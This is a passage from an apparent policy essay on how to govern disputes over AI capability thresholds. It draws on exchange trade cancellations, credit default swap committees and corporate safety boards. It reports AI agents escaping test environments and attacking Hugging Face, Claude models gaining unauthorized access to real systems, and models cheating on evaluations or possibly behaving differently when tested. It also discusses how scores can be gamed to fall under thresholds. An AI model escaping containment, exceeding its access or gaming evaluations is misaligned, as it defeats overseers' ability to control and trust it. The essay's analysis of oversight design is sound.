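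The FCA thought the largest cause of the spike was the interaction between the LME's market and big positions held outside it, which the exchange could not see at the time. But the LME accepted that its own failings had made the price rise faster, according to Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*.

The FCA also understood the bands differently from the courts. Males described them as a check against mistakes, which a trader could pass by confirming that an order was genuine. The FCA found that the LME had designed the static band to restrain genuine trades too, when they moved the price too fast. The FCA's reading might not have changed the result in court, because the spike threatened defaults whatever had caused it.

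So the LME could lawfully cancel trades to contain a crisis that its own controls had made worse. The court found that the LME's ruling was within its powers, but a court that gives an expert body latitude might uphold several different rulings on the same facts. To decide whether to believe the LME's ruling, an outsider has to ask whether the LME would have made it even if the market had been orderly. On 7 March, with the price up by more than 65%, its managers decided that the market was not yet disorderly. On 8 March, declaring the market disorderly allowed the LME to avoid a margin call that might have ruined some of its members.

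The finding of disorder is still easy to believe, because anyone can see that the price rose 44% in 24 minutes. The midnight cut-off is less convincing, because it included trades made hours before the worst of the spike, and the LME's rule contained no measure of disorder from which a trader could have worked out that time. With a published measure, Elliott could have checked the cut-off, even if it had still lost its case.

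### What an AI rule can fix in advance

American exchanges and the LME all had numerical thresholds that people could set aside. The same is true of OpenAI's indicative scores. Removing that discretion would be harder for an AI body than it was for the SEC, because an exchange can directly observe the price of a trade.

A capability score depends on how many attempts the testers make. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain kind of cyberattack in 2% of attempts, each independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.98^*k*, which is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. If a rule set the threshold at a 50% chance of at least one success, this model would be under it with 34 attempts and over it with 35. A rule that sets the threshold without setting the number of attempts therefore lets the testers decide whether the model crosses it.

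Test scores also have a ceiling, so a model that scores 100% might be just short of the real threshold or far beyond it. Astra and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached that ceiling on some of their tests. Nickel at $101,000, by contrast, was plainly further out of line than nickel at $60,000.

A body can deal with part of this by fixing the test protocol before it sees the model. The protocol would list the tasks, including some hidden from the developers, and name the test to use once scores approach the maximum. OpenAI assembled its new set of browser flaws while it was already assessing Astra. If an outside panel had chosen the set months earlier, critics would have had less reason to wonder whether the choice affected the result. The protocol can also fix the level of effort: the number of attempts, the hours of expert work, the computing budget, the tools, and whether testers use a version of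 the model that rarely refuses.

The rule also needs a default for unclear results. OpenAI, for example, treats the model as over the threshold. The rule should state the default for every condition, to avoid another dispute like the one over long-range autonomy.

Under the 2009 rules, American exchanges generally had to start reviewing a trade within 30 minutes and finish within another 30. An AI panel would need weeks, and a default ruling would take effect if it ran out of time. But if the default were that the threshold had been crossed, rivals on the panel could hold up a competitor's model by doing nothing. A missed deadline should therefore also send the case to different people.

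The LME's experience suggests taking particular care over who may suspend or amend the rule. The rule should at least name them, require them to record each change as they make it, and exempt models already under test from amendments. The LME kept no reliable log of its band settings. The FCA asked about the static bands on 6 April 2022 and did not learn until 19 May that staff had suspended them.

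US exchanges filed their amendments in June 2010. The SEC published them, considered nine comment letters and approved them in September for a trial ending in December. Even without a supervisor such as the SEC, the AI developers' planned body could publish proposed changes, answer objections and wait before applying the changes.

### The case for keeping some discretion

Knight Capital, a trading firm, told the SEC that it preferred principles to numerical thresholds, particularly for thinly traded stocks and when important news had just come out. With a fixed price band, an exchange might cancel a sound trade because real news had moved the price. A fixed capability score can similarly mislead if the model has seen the test questions in training.

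A rule based on numbers can also exclude useful evidence. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was some of the best evidence available of what OpenAI's models could do, but it was not a score on any scheduled test, so a panel bound to its list of tests would have had to ignore it.

Fixed thresholds also invite manipulation. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, warned the SEC that a trader could disrupt trading in one more stock so that an event fell under the 30% threshold instead of the 10% one. The SEC replied that it would pursue manipulators and review the thresholds during the trial period. An AI developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold without weakening its other abilities, and a panel would need some freedom to respond.

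One compromise is to allow discretion in only one direction. The American rules before 2010 did this, since exchanges could let a trade outside the band stand but could not cancel one inside it. Similarly, an AI panel could be allowed to find that a model had crossed a threshold despite low scores, but not to clear a model that scored above the mark. A clearance would then mean that the model had stayed under a mark everyone knew beforehand, and that a panel wanting to please the developer could not have waived that limit.

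This approach would cause more false alarms, because a high score does not prove that a model has crossed the threshold. On a saturated test, almost every new model would score above the mark. The protocol could reduce false alarms by giving the developer a second, harder test, also chosen in advance. For biological weapons, this might be a study of how much the model helps novices with harmless laboratory work. Competitors on the panel might still misuse the power to rule "crossed", so the panel should have to publish its evidence whenever it overrides a low score.

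## Choosing the panel: credit default committees whose members hold stakes

Even carefully written rules leave a panel some discretion, so it matters who sits on it and what they stand to gain. Since 2009, large traders in credit default swaps have ruled on disputes that can determine what they themselves pay or receive, although the obvious precaution would be to exclude anyone with a stake in the outcome. One of these traders is Elliott, the investment group that lost its case over the cancelled nickel trades.

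A credit default swap works much like insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays a fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower suffers a *credit event*, such as bankruptcy, a missed payment or certain kinds of debt restructuring. The payout depends on how much value the debt has lost. If an auction after the event prices the debt at 30% of face value, someone who sold $10 million of protection owes $7 million. Because the seller pays what the buyer receives, the two sides want opposite answers about whether a credit event has occurred.

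Until 2009, each buyer of credit default protection claimed separately from its own seller. One disputed claim could delay others, because many firms buy protection from one party and sell it to another. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, later commissioned the law firm Linklaters to review the committee system that replaced this process. *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024) found that everyone consulted wanted some process that binds the whole market.

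### How the committees rule

Five Determinations Committees, one for each region, rule for everyone who uses the standard contract. The rules provide for 15 voting members on each: ten dealers, mostly large banks, and five investment firms. Dealers qualify mainly by trading volume. Fewer firms want the job than there are seats, and in 2025 the European committee had only eight dealers and three investment firms.

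Any party to a standard swap may ask the committee a question, and may do so anonymously. At least one member must agree to consider the question, or two if it is anonymous. The party asking must supply public information, such as reports from two public sources, a statement by the borrower or a court filing. Members may rely only on information that is public or that they can publish, so a credit event can occur without the committee having enough evidence to confirm it.

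A ruling either way takes 80% of the votes, which means 12 of 15 on a full committee and 9 of 11 on the European one. Members must vote unless the borrower is the member itself or an affiliate, and they cannot recuse themselves because of a financial stake. The committees publish each member's vote. Regulators can compare these votes with the positions that firms must report, but the public cannot.

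If neither answer gets 80%, the question goes to three outside reviewers. The current procedure dates from the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2020). Each reviewer picks the "better answer" from those the members supported, and two of the three votes decide the question. The size of the committee's majority makes no difference, so two reviewers can overturn a vote of eight to three. The reviewers read briefs from both sides, may hold a hearing, and must base their decision on the information available when the committee voted. The standard timetable gives them 12 business days.

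The reviewers face stricter conflict-of-interest rules than the members do. They must disclose any investment in the borrower, they may recuse themselves, and anyone who has worked for a committee member in the previous three years is ineligible. But the committee chooses the reviewers. If its members cannot agree unanimously on three names, an 80% majority can strike candidates from the list, and the committee's secretary draws at random from the rest.

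### When the vote splits

Most questions are easy. According to ISDA, by March 2012 members had unanimously decided about 96% of more than 900 questions. Linklaters counted only four referrals to outside reviewers up to April 2024.

The Greek debt restructuring of 2012 drew criticism because the European committee first ruled that no credit event had occurred and soon afterwards that one had. Between the two rulings, Greece had used collective action clauses, which force all bondholders to accept a deal that enough of them support. ISDA reasonably replied that the facts had changed. A panel that rules on the facts at a particular date should rule differently if the facts later change, as an AI panel should if a developer retrains a model.

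Split votes are a better test of the system. In 2009, members voted nine to six that Cemex, a Mexican cement company, had not suffered a credit event, but the reviewers ruled that it had. In the 2015 case of Novo Banco, a Portuguese bank, the majority against a credit event fell one vote short of 80%. ISDA reported that all three reviewers agreed with the majority.

The next split over whether a credit event had occurred concerned Ardagh, an Irish packaging maker. In July 2025, it agreed with many of its creditors to exchange their notes for new debt or shares. By mid-August, holders of 99% of its main secured and unsecured notes had signed up. On 29 September, the company formally asked noteholders to approve the changes, and the deal closed on 12 November. The committee agreed that a credit event had occurred by the closing date but could not agree whether it had occurred earlier.

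The date mattered because some swaps last only a few months and might have expired before the deal closed. The closing also wiped out the unsecured notes, which traders would normally have used in the auction that sets the payout. Bloomberg's *CDS Payout Uncertainty Is Pushing Investors Out of Ardagh Trade* reported that some buyers gave up their positions rather than wait for a ruling, and put the net protection outstanding at $165 million. *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025), by Jones Day, the law firm that argued for the earlier date, put the gross figure, before offsetting purchases against sales, at more than $3.5 billion.

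Under the standard contract, a restructuring can count once the borrower has agreed it with enough creditors to bind them all. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2025) records that in October, four banks voted that this had already happened, while the other four banks and all three investment firms voted that it had not. In early November, a majority took the question back from outside review, which the rules allow when relevant new information appears. The members voted again, this time on four possible dates, and split exactly as before.

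On 15 December, the three London barristers on the External Review Panel unanimously sided with the four banks (*Decision*, 2025). The other side had argued that the agreement did not bind creditors while important conditions remained, though minor formalities could be outstanding. The barristers counted six versions of that test and pointed out that a committee limited to public information might not know which conditions remained. In their view, a contract binds the people who make it even if they must meet further conditions before carrying it out, and the existing terms of the notes bound the minority to the majority's choice. They accepted that, as a result, a deal could cause a credit event and later fall through.

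In both Cemex and Ardagh, a simple majority of members would have reached the opposite decision from the reviewers. Three cases are too few to estimate how often committees err, and reviewers can be wrong too. But without the 80% rule, nobody outside the committee would have heard the minority's case in either dispute.

### Whether members vote for their own positions

The legal scholar Dan Awrey, whom Linklaters quotes, warned in 2015 that dealers might "vote their book", choosing whichever answer pays them. He also thought members could trade votes, giving support now in return for help later. Since 2016, the rules have required firms to have written policies on conflicts and to send delegates who are sufficiently independent of the trading desks. But the delegates may know their firm's position and discuss the case with its traders, and the committees do not check whether firms follow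 their policies. One regulator reminded Linklaters that banks had such policies when they manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate.

The Ardagh case shows why people worry about committee members' stakes. Alderson's *Ardagh CDS trigger referred to external panel after splitting DC* cited a Financial Times report that Deutsche Bank was among the holders of another class of Ardagh notes who might hold up the restructuring. Deutsche Bank sat on the committee and voted against an early credit event. It later abstained on the terms of the auction, according to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2026). Outsiders had reason to wonder whether the bank's notes influenced its vote, but no way to find out. Nothing suggests that they did, and it is not clear from the notes alone which answer would have paid the bank more overall.

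ISDA argues that the committees balance opposing interests, since buyers and sellers both have seats and neither side should be able to reach 80% of the vote alone. Traders know the contracts well and can rule quickly, and a firm that helps establish a self-serving interpretation may lose by it in the next case. In a reply to a critical Bloomberg article, ISDA added that firms must be able to justify their published votes to regulators who can see their positions. It also said that it is not a self-regulatory organization, because public agencies regulate the market.

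This defence works only if the stakes are divided evenly enough that neither side can decide the vote alone. If 12 of 15 members had sold protection on a borrower, they could rule out a credit event by voting for their own interests, and the three buyers could not force an outside review. On the European committee, nine sellers would be enough. ISDA considers it "highly likely" that a committee will include both buyers and sellers, but that does not guarantee enough of each to block the other. ISDA also notes that dealers and investment firms have appeared on both sides of split votes. But ISDA itself says the distinction that matters is between buyers and sellers, and the published votes do not show which members were buyers and which were sellers.

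A direct test would compare members' votes on contested questions with their net positions at the time. Regulators have the data to do this. Linklaters did not attempt such a test, because ISDA had asked it not to review the substance of the committees' decisions.

Linklaters recommended allowing recusal, keeping delegates from knowing their firm's net position, and adding up to three independent members, such as retired judges. It favoured three because together they could block a ruling, which needs 80% of the vote. Three could narrowly do so on a committee with 11 ordinary members, who would hold 79% of the 14 votes, but not on one with 12, who would hold exactly 80% of the 15.

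ISDA has so far concentrated on how the committees make their rules. IFR reported that more than 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey supported a separate governance body, and ISDA created one in July 2025 after a further consultation that May. The new Governance Committee can change the rules but cannot take part in rulings (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2025). Some of the firms on it also make rulings: the minutes of the committee's first meeting (Credit Derivatives Governance Committee, 2025) list Barclays, BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan, all of which voted on Ardagh.

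The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (March 2026) called for publishing reasons after each ruling. The draft would leave out dissenting views unless all the voting members agreed to include them, which could hide useful warnings. BNP Paribas cast the only yes vote on an earlier Ardagh question, before three other banks joined it in October. The draft does not provide for independent members or recusal for conflicts of interest.

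### A panel of AI developers

AI developers would not oppose each other as reliably as buyers and sellers of swaps do. They all benefit from lenient thresholds, and a ruling that clears one company's model makes it easier to clear the next. The vote trading that Awrey feared would also be more tempting, because each developer expects its own models to come before the panel. Rivalry gives developers a reason to vote against each other, but a company that does so may have to meet the same standard a few months later.

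Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had a seat on a five-member panel with two independent members, and a ruling required 80% of the votes, or four. In the worst case for safety, the developers would always vote "not crossed" and would need only one independent member to agree in order to clear a model. Suppose also that each independent member, judging separately, votes "not crossed" for 30% of models that have crossed the threshold. Both would then vote "crossed" for 49% of those models (0.7 × 0.7), and the panel would clear the other 51%.

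If the developer under review steps aside, four voters remain. Since 80% of four is 3.2, all four must agree, so either independent member can block a clearance. The table shows results for this panel and for panels with more independent members.

| Panel | Votes needed | Share cleared of models that have crossed | Share cleared of models that have not |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 developers, 2 independents | 4 of 5 | 51% | 99% |
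| Same panel, developer under review recused | 4 of 4 | 9% | 81% |
| 2 developers, 3 independents | 4 of 5 | 22% | 97% |
| Same panel, developer under review recused | 4 of 4 | 3% | 73% |
| 5 independents | 4 of 5 | 3% | 92% |

Recusal seems to work very well here only because it raises the required share of votes from 80% to 100%. If three of the four remaining votes were enough, the first panel would again clear 51% of the models that had crossed the threshold, because recusal removes one lenient vote and leaves two others. It may not remove every direct stake either. Google is an investor in Anthropic, so it would still have an interest in a case from which Anthropic had stepped aside.

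Replacing the two developers with independent members reduces misses about as much as recusing them does, and the resulting panel of five independents clears far more of the models that are under the threshold. The 3% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the independents make unrelated mistakes. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together.

If the two rivals instead always vote "crossed", the panel can never clear the model. It can rule against the model only if both independents agree with the rivals, which would happen for only 1% of models under the threshold. The other 99% would go to outside review. The 80% rule stops competitors from ruling against a developer on their own, but it lets them delay the decision. The Ardagh reviewers ruled more than five weeks after the committee's second vote, longer than OpenAI's whole review of Astra, so such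 a delay could be worth a lot to a rival.

Outside reviewers would also be harder to choose. When buyers and sellers agree on three reviewers, each side has had a chance to reject anyone who favours the other, whereas AI developers may agree on three because they all expect those reviewers to be lenient.

The reviewers' skills matter too. The Ardagh dispute was mainly about the meaning of a clause, which suited barristers. The two sides also disagreed about whether an early credit event would be good for the market, but the barristers wrote that they could not reach an informed view on this without data or expert evidence. A similar panel could have interpreted the disputed clause in OpenAI's framework but would have struggled to assess GPT-5.3-Codex itself.

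Publishing votes would be more useful for an AI panel than for the swap committees. Everyone would know whose model was under review, so outsiders could see whether developers routinely cleared one another. They would still need the panel's reasons and evidence, because a long run of clearances could also mean the models were under the threshold.

### Independent majorities and limits on personal stakes

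FINRA, the American brokerage regulator, gives outsiders a majority on its board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, mid-size and large firms. Hearing panels, rather than the board, make the initial decisions in contested disciplinary cases. An AI body could divide the work in a similar way, giving developers a minority of the seats on the board that writes its rules and none on the panels that judge particular models. Developers' engineers could still explain the evidence to those panels.

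Independent members can hold a majority on a panel and still be unable to rule on their own if a ruling requires 80% of the votes. On a board of 22, a ruling would take 18 votes, so the ten industry governors could block any ruling. On a five-member panel, two developers could prevent three independents from ruling that a model has crossed the threshold. One solution is to require four votes to clear a model but only three to find that it has crossed. The three independents could then rule against a developer on their own, and the two developers would still need two independents to vote with them to clear a model.

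Elections help give influence to firms that would otherwise have little, which is useful when a body writes rules. A smaller developer might notice that only its largest competitors can afford a proposed testing requirement. But the body might have perhaps a dozen members, so if its seats were divided into classes, each class could have only three or four voters. An elected panel member who rules against one of those voters may lose the seat. Long, non-renewable terms would reduce that pressure.

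Cooling-off periods keep out people who have recently worked for a party. In AI, the three-year rule for swap reviewers would exclude many qualified people, because useful experience is recent. In December 2026, it would exclude anyone who had worked for a developer since December 2023, the month OpenAI published its first framework. A one-year period might be a better compromise, with a longer ban on judging a former employer. Members may also favor a company in the hope of a job there, so the body should restrict what they can do after they leave.

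A ban on shareholdings should cover all the developers and their main suppliers and investors, not just the company under review. A panel member with shares in a rival might profit from a ruling that the threshold was crossed, and one with shares in a chipmaker might prefer that no developer ever had to stop training. Former employees may hold shares or options that they cannot sell quickly, and excluding all of them could leave the panel short of people who know how to test these models. Until they have sold, they could advise the panel in public without voting.

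## Using a company's own safety board as the judge

Some developers already have a *safety board* that could review disputed rulings. This is a committee, trust or board inside or attached to one AI company, with a say over its safety decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 calls for independent board-level committees.

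A company's safety board hears only that company's cases, so the developer under review can't step aside as it could on an industry panel. The board's independence therefore has to come from how its members are appointed, what they are told and whether they can be removed for an unwelcome ruling.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has strong formal powers, largely because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on them. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public purpose against profit. Both attorneys general supervise nonprofits like the one that controls OpenAI, and each set conditions for not objecting to the change. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review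 of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also had to sign a contract, which it has not published, giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's safety and security actions. On these matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

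The committee can therefore hold a model back without first deciding whether it has crossed a threshold. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, it could have demanded the missing safeguards whichever reading of the framework was right. That would have dealt with the risk, but the meaning of the disputed clause would still have been unsettled when the next dispute arose.

The nonprofit's board chooses the committee from among its own directors. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is not allowed to sit on the corporation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, doesn't sit on it either. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors do, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. So most of the directors who choose the committee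 also oversee the corporation it judges.

Some board members also have financial interests outside the company. The same review reports that Adam D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to the committee in 2024, held shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected a safety decision, but a ban on holding shares in suppliers would have ruled out that possibility.

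Kolter can attend every meeting of the corporation's board and receives whatever safety information its directors receive. Company leaders also brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, as OpenAI described when it made the committee independent. Both channels depend on management, so if executives do not tell the directors about a problem, Kolter's access to the directors' information will not reveal it.

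A committee with its own investigators could check the facts itself. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, found no public evidence that this committee has any dedicated staff, and the committee's members are all part-time. The California agreement offers a remedy by requiring the corporation to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

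In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that at other times its requests for more data had held up a release. He said the company had not pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what management sends it, since delays cost the company money. But OpenAI has not said which models were delayed or why, and the public learned of the requests only through a lawsuit about something else. The corporation must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, but the agreement does not require it to explain the committee's decisions.

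### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In September 2026, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the opening of the story, which is reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The warning is well supported because the Times had seen the emails. The claim that the company added no security protocols rests on the word of the employees, whom the paper did not name.

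A month earlier, OpenAI had explained in its technical report on the attack that it had turned off certain safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could really do. It thought the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It promised tighter network controls, more monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. These measures address much of what the employees reportedly complained about, but they don't explain why executives had put the schedule first.

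*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports later warnings as well. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. It may not have, in which case it could not use its power to halt things when that power was most needed. Otherwise, it either judged the risk acceptable or failed to act. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, so it may have to examine its own role.

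Even a careful board can rule wrongly when it lacks information. Suppose a safety board that sees the awkward evidence clears only 10% of the models that have crossed a threshold, the same as the careful panel imagined earlier. Without that evidence, it clears 70% of them. If management passes the evidence on half the time, the board clears 40% of these models overall. If a model has a 20% starting chance of having crossed the threshold, that chance falls to 10% after this board clears it, compared with 2.7% after the careful panel does. Replacing the board's members with more independent people would not change the 10% figure.

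### Anthropic's trust and Google's councils

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works mainly by choosing directors. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company. When a trustee's seat falls vacant, the remaining trustees fill it in consultation with Anthropic, according to the company's announcement of a new trustee. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust picks four of the company's seven directors and can stop some company decisions, and calls the Trust opaque. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the Trust's special class of shares entitles it to advance notice of certain major board actions.

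To stop a release, the trustees would probably have to work through the directors they had chosen. That might work over a year or two, but it is an awkward way to settle a dispute about a model due out next week. The Trust's newer power to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports suits such disputes better, because five part-time trustees could not test a model themselves. The Trust is not publicly known to have blocked a release or overruled management.

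A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this point before the company filed to sell shares to the public. The lawyers who described the arrangement called it a "failsafe", and there is a case for one, since otherwise nobody could correct trustees who used their powers badly. Its effect depends on who holds the votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the October 2026 filing, Anthropic's seven co-founders would have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He thought the Trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

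So the Trust is better protected from outside investors than from the people who run Anthropic. That may be a sensible defence against pressure for profits if the founders care more about safety than investors do, but it is less useful when a critic thinks the founders have misjudged a model. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

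Google DeepMind's bodies are closer to management committees. According to the company in 2025, its chief operating officer and its vice president for responsibility chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Shane Legg, a co-founder, led a separate AGI Safety Council concerned with extreme risks. Google's safety framework listed both among the bodies that might review the response when a model came close to a dangerous level. Their members can presumably see almost anything they ask for. But they work for the company they are reviewing, and Google publishes no record of their disagreements, so outsiders have little reason to treat their approval as independent.

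### The panel that would have verified AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI once planned to have outsiders judge a different threshold. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In October 2025, the companies agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim.

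This arrangement had an advantage that safety boards lack. OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, so each had a reason to object to a panel that favoured the other. But the panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had chosen to make. A safety panel with the same design could catch false alarms, but it would miss any case where a company crossed a threshold and didn't declare it.

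The panel seems to have become unnecessary before it heard a case. In February 2026 the companies said the process was unchanged, but on 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced a new agreement. Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 and is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention a panel. Willison (2026) concluded in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the AGI clause was dead, which is probably right because none of the announced terms depends on AGI any more.

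An earlier version of the deal had reportedly defined AGI by profit, as systems able to earn about $100 billion. The two companies tried a verbal definition, a financial one and a panel, then replaced the AGI test with dates and a cap on payments. They could do this because the money was theirs. A company and its safety board should not be able to bargain away a safety threshold this way, since other people would bear much of the risk.

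### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented tribunal that a technology company has created for itself. Meta funds it through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta appoints the trustees, who can remove board members for breaking the code of conduct but not for their rulings. The board publishes its decisions with reasons.

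The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Meta must respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. In its first annual report, which covered the period up to the end of 2021, the board reported 20 decisions, 14 of which overturned Meta's. It had also made 86 recommendations, and by the board's own count, Meta had carried out or reported progress on most of them.

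A reversal rate of 70% shows that a board funded by a company can rule against it. The rate does not mean that Meta got 70% of its decisions wrong, because the board picked hard cases from more than a million appeals. It also does not show what such a board would do when a great deal was at stake, since restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while a ruling that holds back a new AI model could cost its developer a great deal of money.

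Meta has been less willing to comply when the board asked for more than the removal of a post. In 2023 the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta took down the video, as it had to, but declined to suspend the accounts. An AI company would be doing the same if it held back one model but kept the policy under which it had cleared that model.

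Critics also object that the board hears a tiny share of disputes and depends on Meta for the facts. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and Facebook refused to answer seven of them. Although the board had a secure budget and members whom Meta could not easily remove, it learned from The Wall Street Journal later that year about the scale of "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review. The board then said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme.

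### Which decisions to give an inside board

The best argument for an inside board is that some dangers are visible only from inside the company. An industry panel would probably not have known that the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face attack existed, let alone that OpenAI's agents were sending one another messages in May. A safety board with its own staff could have found out and stopped the tests the same day, without waiting for someone to file a dispute.

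An inside board can also act on weak evidence, because pausing a model for a week over an unfounded worry sets the company back only a week. Outsiders can usually believe a decision to pause, since it goes against the company's interest. A safety board is therefore well suited to deciding on pauses, extra tests and tighter security during development. It is also well suited to handling staff complaints, provided that employees can bring them directly to the board. The two OpenAI employees reportedly took their complaints to executives who were trying to meet a release date.

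The main objection is that the board's power may fail in a serious conflict. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal authority over the company and used it to dismiss Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. The 2025 conditions give the present committee some protection by requiring OpenAI to tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. But they do not require the attorney general's consent, and they do not stop the nonprofit's board from replacing the committee's members.

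Better members make a company's safety board a better judge, but only up to a point. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), the new committee member, put the overall risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Someone with those views is unlikely to approve a model just to please management. But outsiders cannot see how he votes or what he is shown, and Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

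An inside board should therefore not decide a contested clearance alone. The clearance favours the company and depends on evidence the company selected, and the people who dispute it usually distrust the company already. Nor should the board alone decide a dispute over what the company promised, or a proposal to loosen a threshold, because it would be interpreting or rewriting its own company's commitments. The board should still hear these cases first, since it may agree with the critics and end the matter. If it sides with management, it should publish its reasons and send the case, with the evidence it saw, to people the company did not choose.

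## Getting the evidence: access, auditors and who pays them

Reviewers whom a company did not choose still depend on it for almost all their evidence, because it holds the model, the test records and the logs of what went wrong. A panel that reads only the company's published report can check whether the argument is consistent, but it can't tell what the company left out.

### What a panel needs to see

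Auditors need transcripts of each step the model took, as well as its test scores. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. It also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges the limitation that models may behave differently when they detect a test.

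The panel also needs a full record of how hard the testers tried, so that it can judge how far the model's real ability might exceed its score. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs capability tests at the model's maximum reasoning effort and safety tests at the lowest settings it offers. Both choices are sensible, since most people use the low settings. But OpenAI described the capability results as an upper bound, while its Preparedness Framework treats such results as a lower bound.

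METR has an "assurance checklist" of questions about things that could make its results misleading. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its findings on GPT-5. But those answers came from the company under review, so a panel should be able to check some of them against the records.

A company can easily miss incidents in its own records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling records for METR. These contained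 a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not know about it when it published its February report on that model's sabotage risks. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

A panel must also be able to test a version of the model without safeguards, because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be able to. Such versions are dangerous to handle. In all four incidents, Claude was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. The panel should probably test in a sealed environment on the developer's premises instead of taking a copy away, and have its own engineers check that the environment is sealed.

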